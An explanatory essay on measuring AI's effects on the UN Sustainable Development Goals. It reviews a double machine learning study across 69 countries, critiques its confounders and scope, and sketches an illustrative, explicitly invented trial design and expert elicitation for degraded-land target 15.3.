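Researchers can look for AI's effects in national statistics instead of asking experts. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *The global diffusion of artificial intelligence exposes an efficiency–transformation gap* for 69 countries from 2000 to 2023. They gave each country a yearly AI score and compared it with scores for seven of the 17 Goals.

Rich countries tend to have more AI and better schools, so a simple comparison would credit AI with the effects of wealth. Wu and colleagues used double machine learning to deal with this. One program predicts a country's score on a Goal from eight other facts about it, including income, population and the quality of government. Another program predicts its AI score from the same facts. The researchers subtract both predictions from the real values and keep what is left over. They then check whether countries with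 more AI than expected also do better on the Goal than expected:

effect of AI = Σ (leftover Goal score × leftover AI score) ÷ Σ (leftover AI score)²

For example, three invented countries might have leftover AI scores of +0.2, −0.1 and −0.1 and leftover Goal scores of +3, −2 and −1. The top of the formula is 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.9 and the bottom is 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.06. The effect is 0.9 / 0.06 = 15, so an extra 0.1 on the AI score goes with an extra 1.5 points on the Goal.

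The programs can pick up complicated patterns that an ordinary regression would miss. To stop them from memorising the answers, the researchers divided the data into six parts and predicted each part with programs trained on the other five.

The table shows the results beside the 2020 marks. Where Vinuesa and colleagues give no total for a Goal in the text of their article, the table shows the share for the Goal's group.

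| Goal | Targets marked as helped in 2020 | Wu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3, health | Society group, 82% | Gain in the full model, but not stable |
| 4, education | All | Robust gain |
| 7, energy | All | Robust gain |
| 9, industry and innovation | Economy group, 70% | Robust gain |
| 11, cities | All | Gain in the main model, reversed in some others |
| 12, responsible consumption | Economy group, 70% | No robust effect |
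| 13, climate | At least 3 of 5 | No robust effect |

The two sets of findings agree on education and energy. They differ most on climate, where the 2020 team found many possible uses but the statistics show no clear benefit. Rebound may explain part of the gap. Wu and colleagues also found that more AI was associated with less energy use per dollar of output but also less green innovation, which they interpret as a short-term effect of building digital infrastructure.

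This is closer to what policymakers want to know than a count of publications, but there are reasons for caution. The AI score combines AI patents and papers with industrial robots, secure internet servers, research staff and general readiness for new technology, so a country with many scientists and hardly any AI could score well. One of the UN's indicators for Goal 9 is the number of researchers per million people. If the Goal 9 score used in the comparison includes that indicator, research staff would count towards both scores.

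Wu and colleagues acknowledge that corruption, political shocks or the pandemic could have affected both AI and the Goals. Some of the eight factors they adjusted for, including the share of clean energy and carbon dioxide emissions per person, are also close to the outcomes themselves. If AI cut a country's emissions, adjusting for emissions would hide much of that benefit. The lack of a measured effect on climate is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears.

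The study leaves out ten Goals, including poverty, hunger, gender equality, oceans and life on land. It also leaves out countries with poor data, which are often the poorest. The largest gains were in countries with low human development, but that group included only India, Morocco and Pakistan. The data end in 2023, so they cover hardly any of the period in which people have used language models widely.

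### Target 15.3, reworked

The 2020 article supports its mark for target 15.3, on degraded land, with the note on one watershed in Iran. A better entry would start by choosing a tool and a place. Suppose the tool is an AI service that spots early signs of degradation in satellite images and alerts local land officers, and the place is the dry districts of Senegal and Kenya. All the results below are invented.

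Indicator 15.3.1 already measures the share of a country's land that is degraded, based on changes in land cover, plant growth and soil carbon. If any of the three gets worse, the land counts as degraded. By the UN's figures, the global share rose from 11.3% in 2015 to 15.5% in 2019.

The team publishes a protocol under which a study counts only if it compares the condition of land where people used such alerts with that of similar land where they didn't. Two coders with no stake in satellites or AI screen the papers separately and publish how often they agreed. The Iranian note doesn't qualify because nobody used its maps to manage land, so it goes on the gap map under "accuracy of monitoring". The coders find nothing for the column "change in land condition", so the certainty of any benefit is very low by GRADE's standards.

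Next, the team needs a comparison. It persuades the two governments to randomly assign 90 districts to three groups of 30. The first group gets the alerts from 2027. The second gets the same amount of money for proven methods, such as stone barriers that slow soil loss, because the alternative to AI is rarely to do nothing. The third gets the alerts in 2031.

Measurement needs as much care as the comparison. The two methods in the Iranian note gave estimates of bare land in 1984 that differed by 16% of the watershed. A difference that large would hide an effect of one or two percentage points. The team therefore measures all 90 districts with one method, which must not be the alert service's own software. The team also sends people who don't know which group a district is in to check sample plots on the ground. Soil carbon changes slowly, so the team reports plant growth separately.

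Eight people, including soil scientists, land officers, someone who works with herders and someone who evaluates aid projects, then go through the IDEA steps. They also answer test questions about the results of earlier restoration projects. The organisers ask them to estimate the degraded share without the alerts, and then how much the alerts would change it. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (2026), a guide for medical trials, recommends treating such paired estimates as linked, because experts tend to base one on the other.

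| | 2020 table | Reworked entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | AI helps with target 15.3 | Alerts reduce the degraded share of land in dry districts of Senegal and Kenya by the end of 2030, compared with districts that have no alerts |
| Evidence | Published studies of mapping | No study of the effect on land; very low certainty |
| Size | None | 0.6 percentage points less degraded land (80% range: 2.0 less to 0.4 more) |
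| Chance of a cut of at least 1 point | None | 30% for the alerts, 55% for stone barriers at the same cost |
| Harm | A separate label, if any | 15% chance that over 1,000 herding families lose grazing land because of the alerts |

The new entry is more useful even before the results are in. A minister who reads it would probably pay for stone barriers and test the alerts on a small scale. The 30% forecast that the alerts will cut degradation by one point will score 0.09 if they fail and 0.49 if they succeed. Either result would also fill a cell in the gap map.

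The entry is narrow and does not cover AI that breeds drought-resistant grass or helps farmers choose crops. Each of those would need its own entry, and the entries could not be added up to a total.

### Missing data and urgent decisions

The objection that most targets lack the data for this is weaker than it was when the Goals were new. Assubayeva and Marco report that the share of clearly defined indicators with good coverage of countries rose from 36% in 2016 to 66% in 2022.

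National trends alone can't isolate the effect of a technology, but a project can collect its own data, as the tutor trials did. Where that is impossible, as it may be for effective institutions, the entry should be "unknown", because any other label would hide the lack of data.

More data also give assessors more measures to choose from. Assubayeva and Marco point out that countries track inequality with two measures that are hard to compare, the Gini index and the Palma ratio. A team that chose between them after seeing the results could pick the one that looked more favorable, so it has to specify the measure in the protocol beforehand.

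The other objection is that governments are buying AI now and can't wait until 2030 for the results of a trial. Expert elicitation is meant for such cases. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* (2010) calls it one of the only options when policy cannot wait for conclusive evidence. The Great Barrier Reef exercise took five weeks and needed little more than a conference call, emails and forms, and Hemming and colleagues think the same work could be done in a two-day workshop.

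An estimate made in five weeks will rest on thin evidence, and Morgan insists that elicitation is not a cheap replacement for research. But a government can usually act and learn at the same time. Few ministries can put a new system in every school or district at once. If they draw lots to decide which places go first, as Peru did with its laptops, the places still waiting become the comparison group at almost no extra cost.
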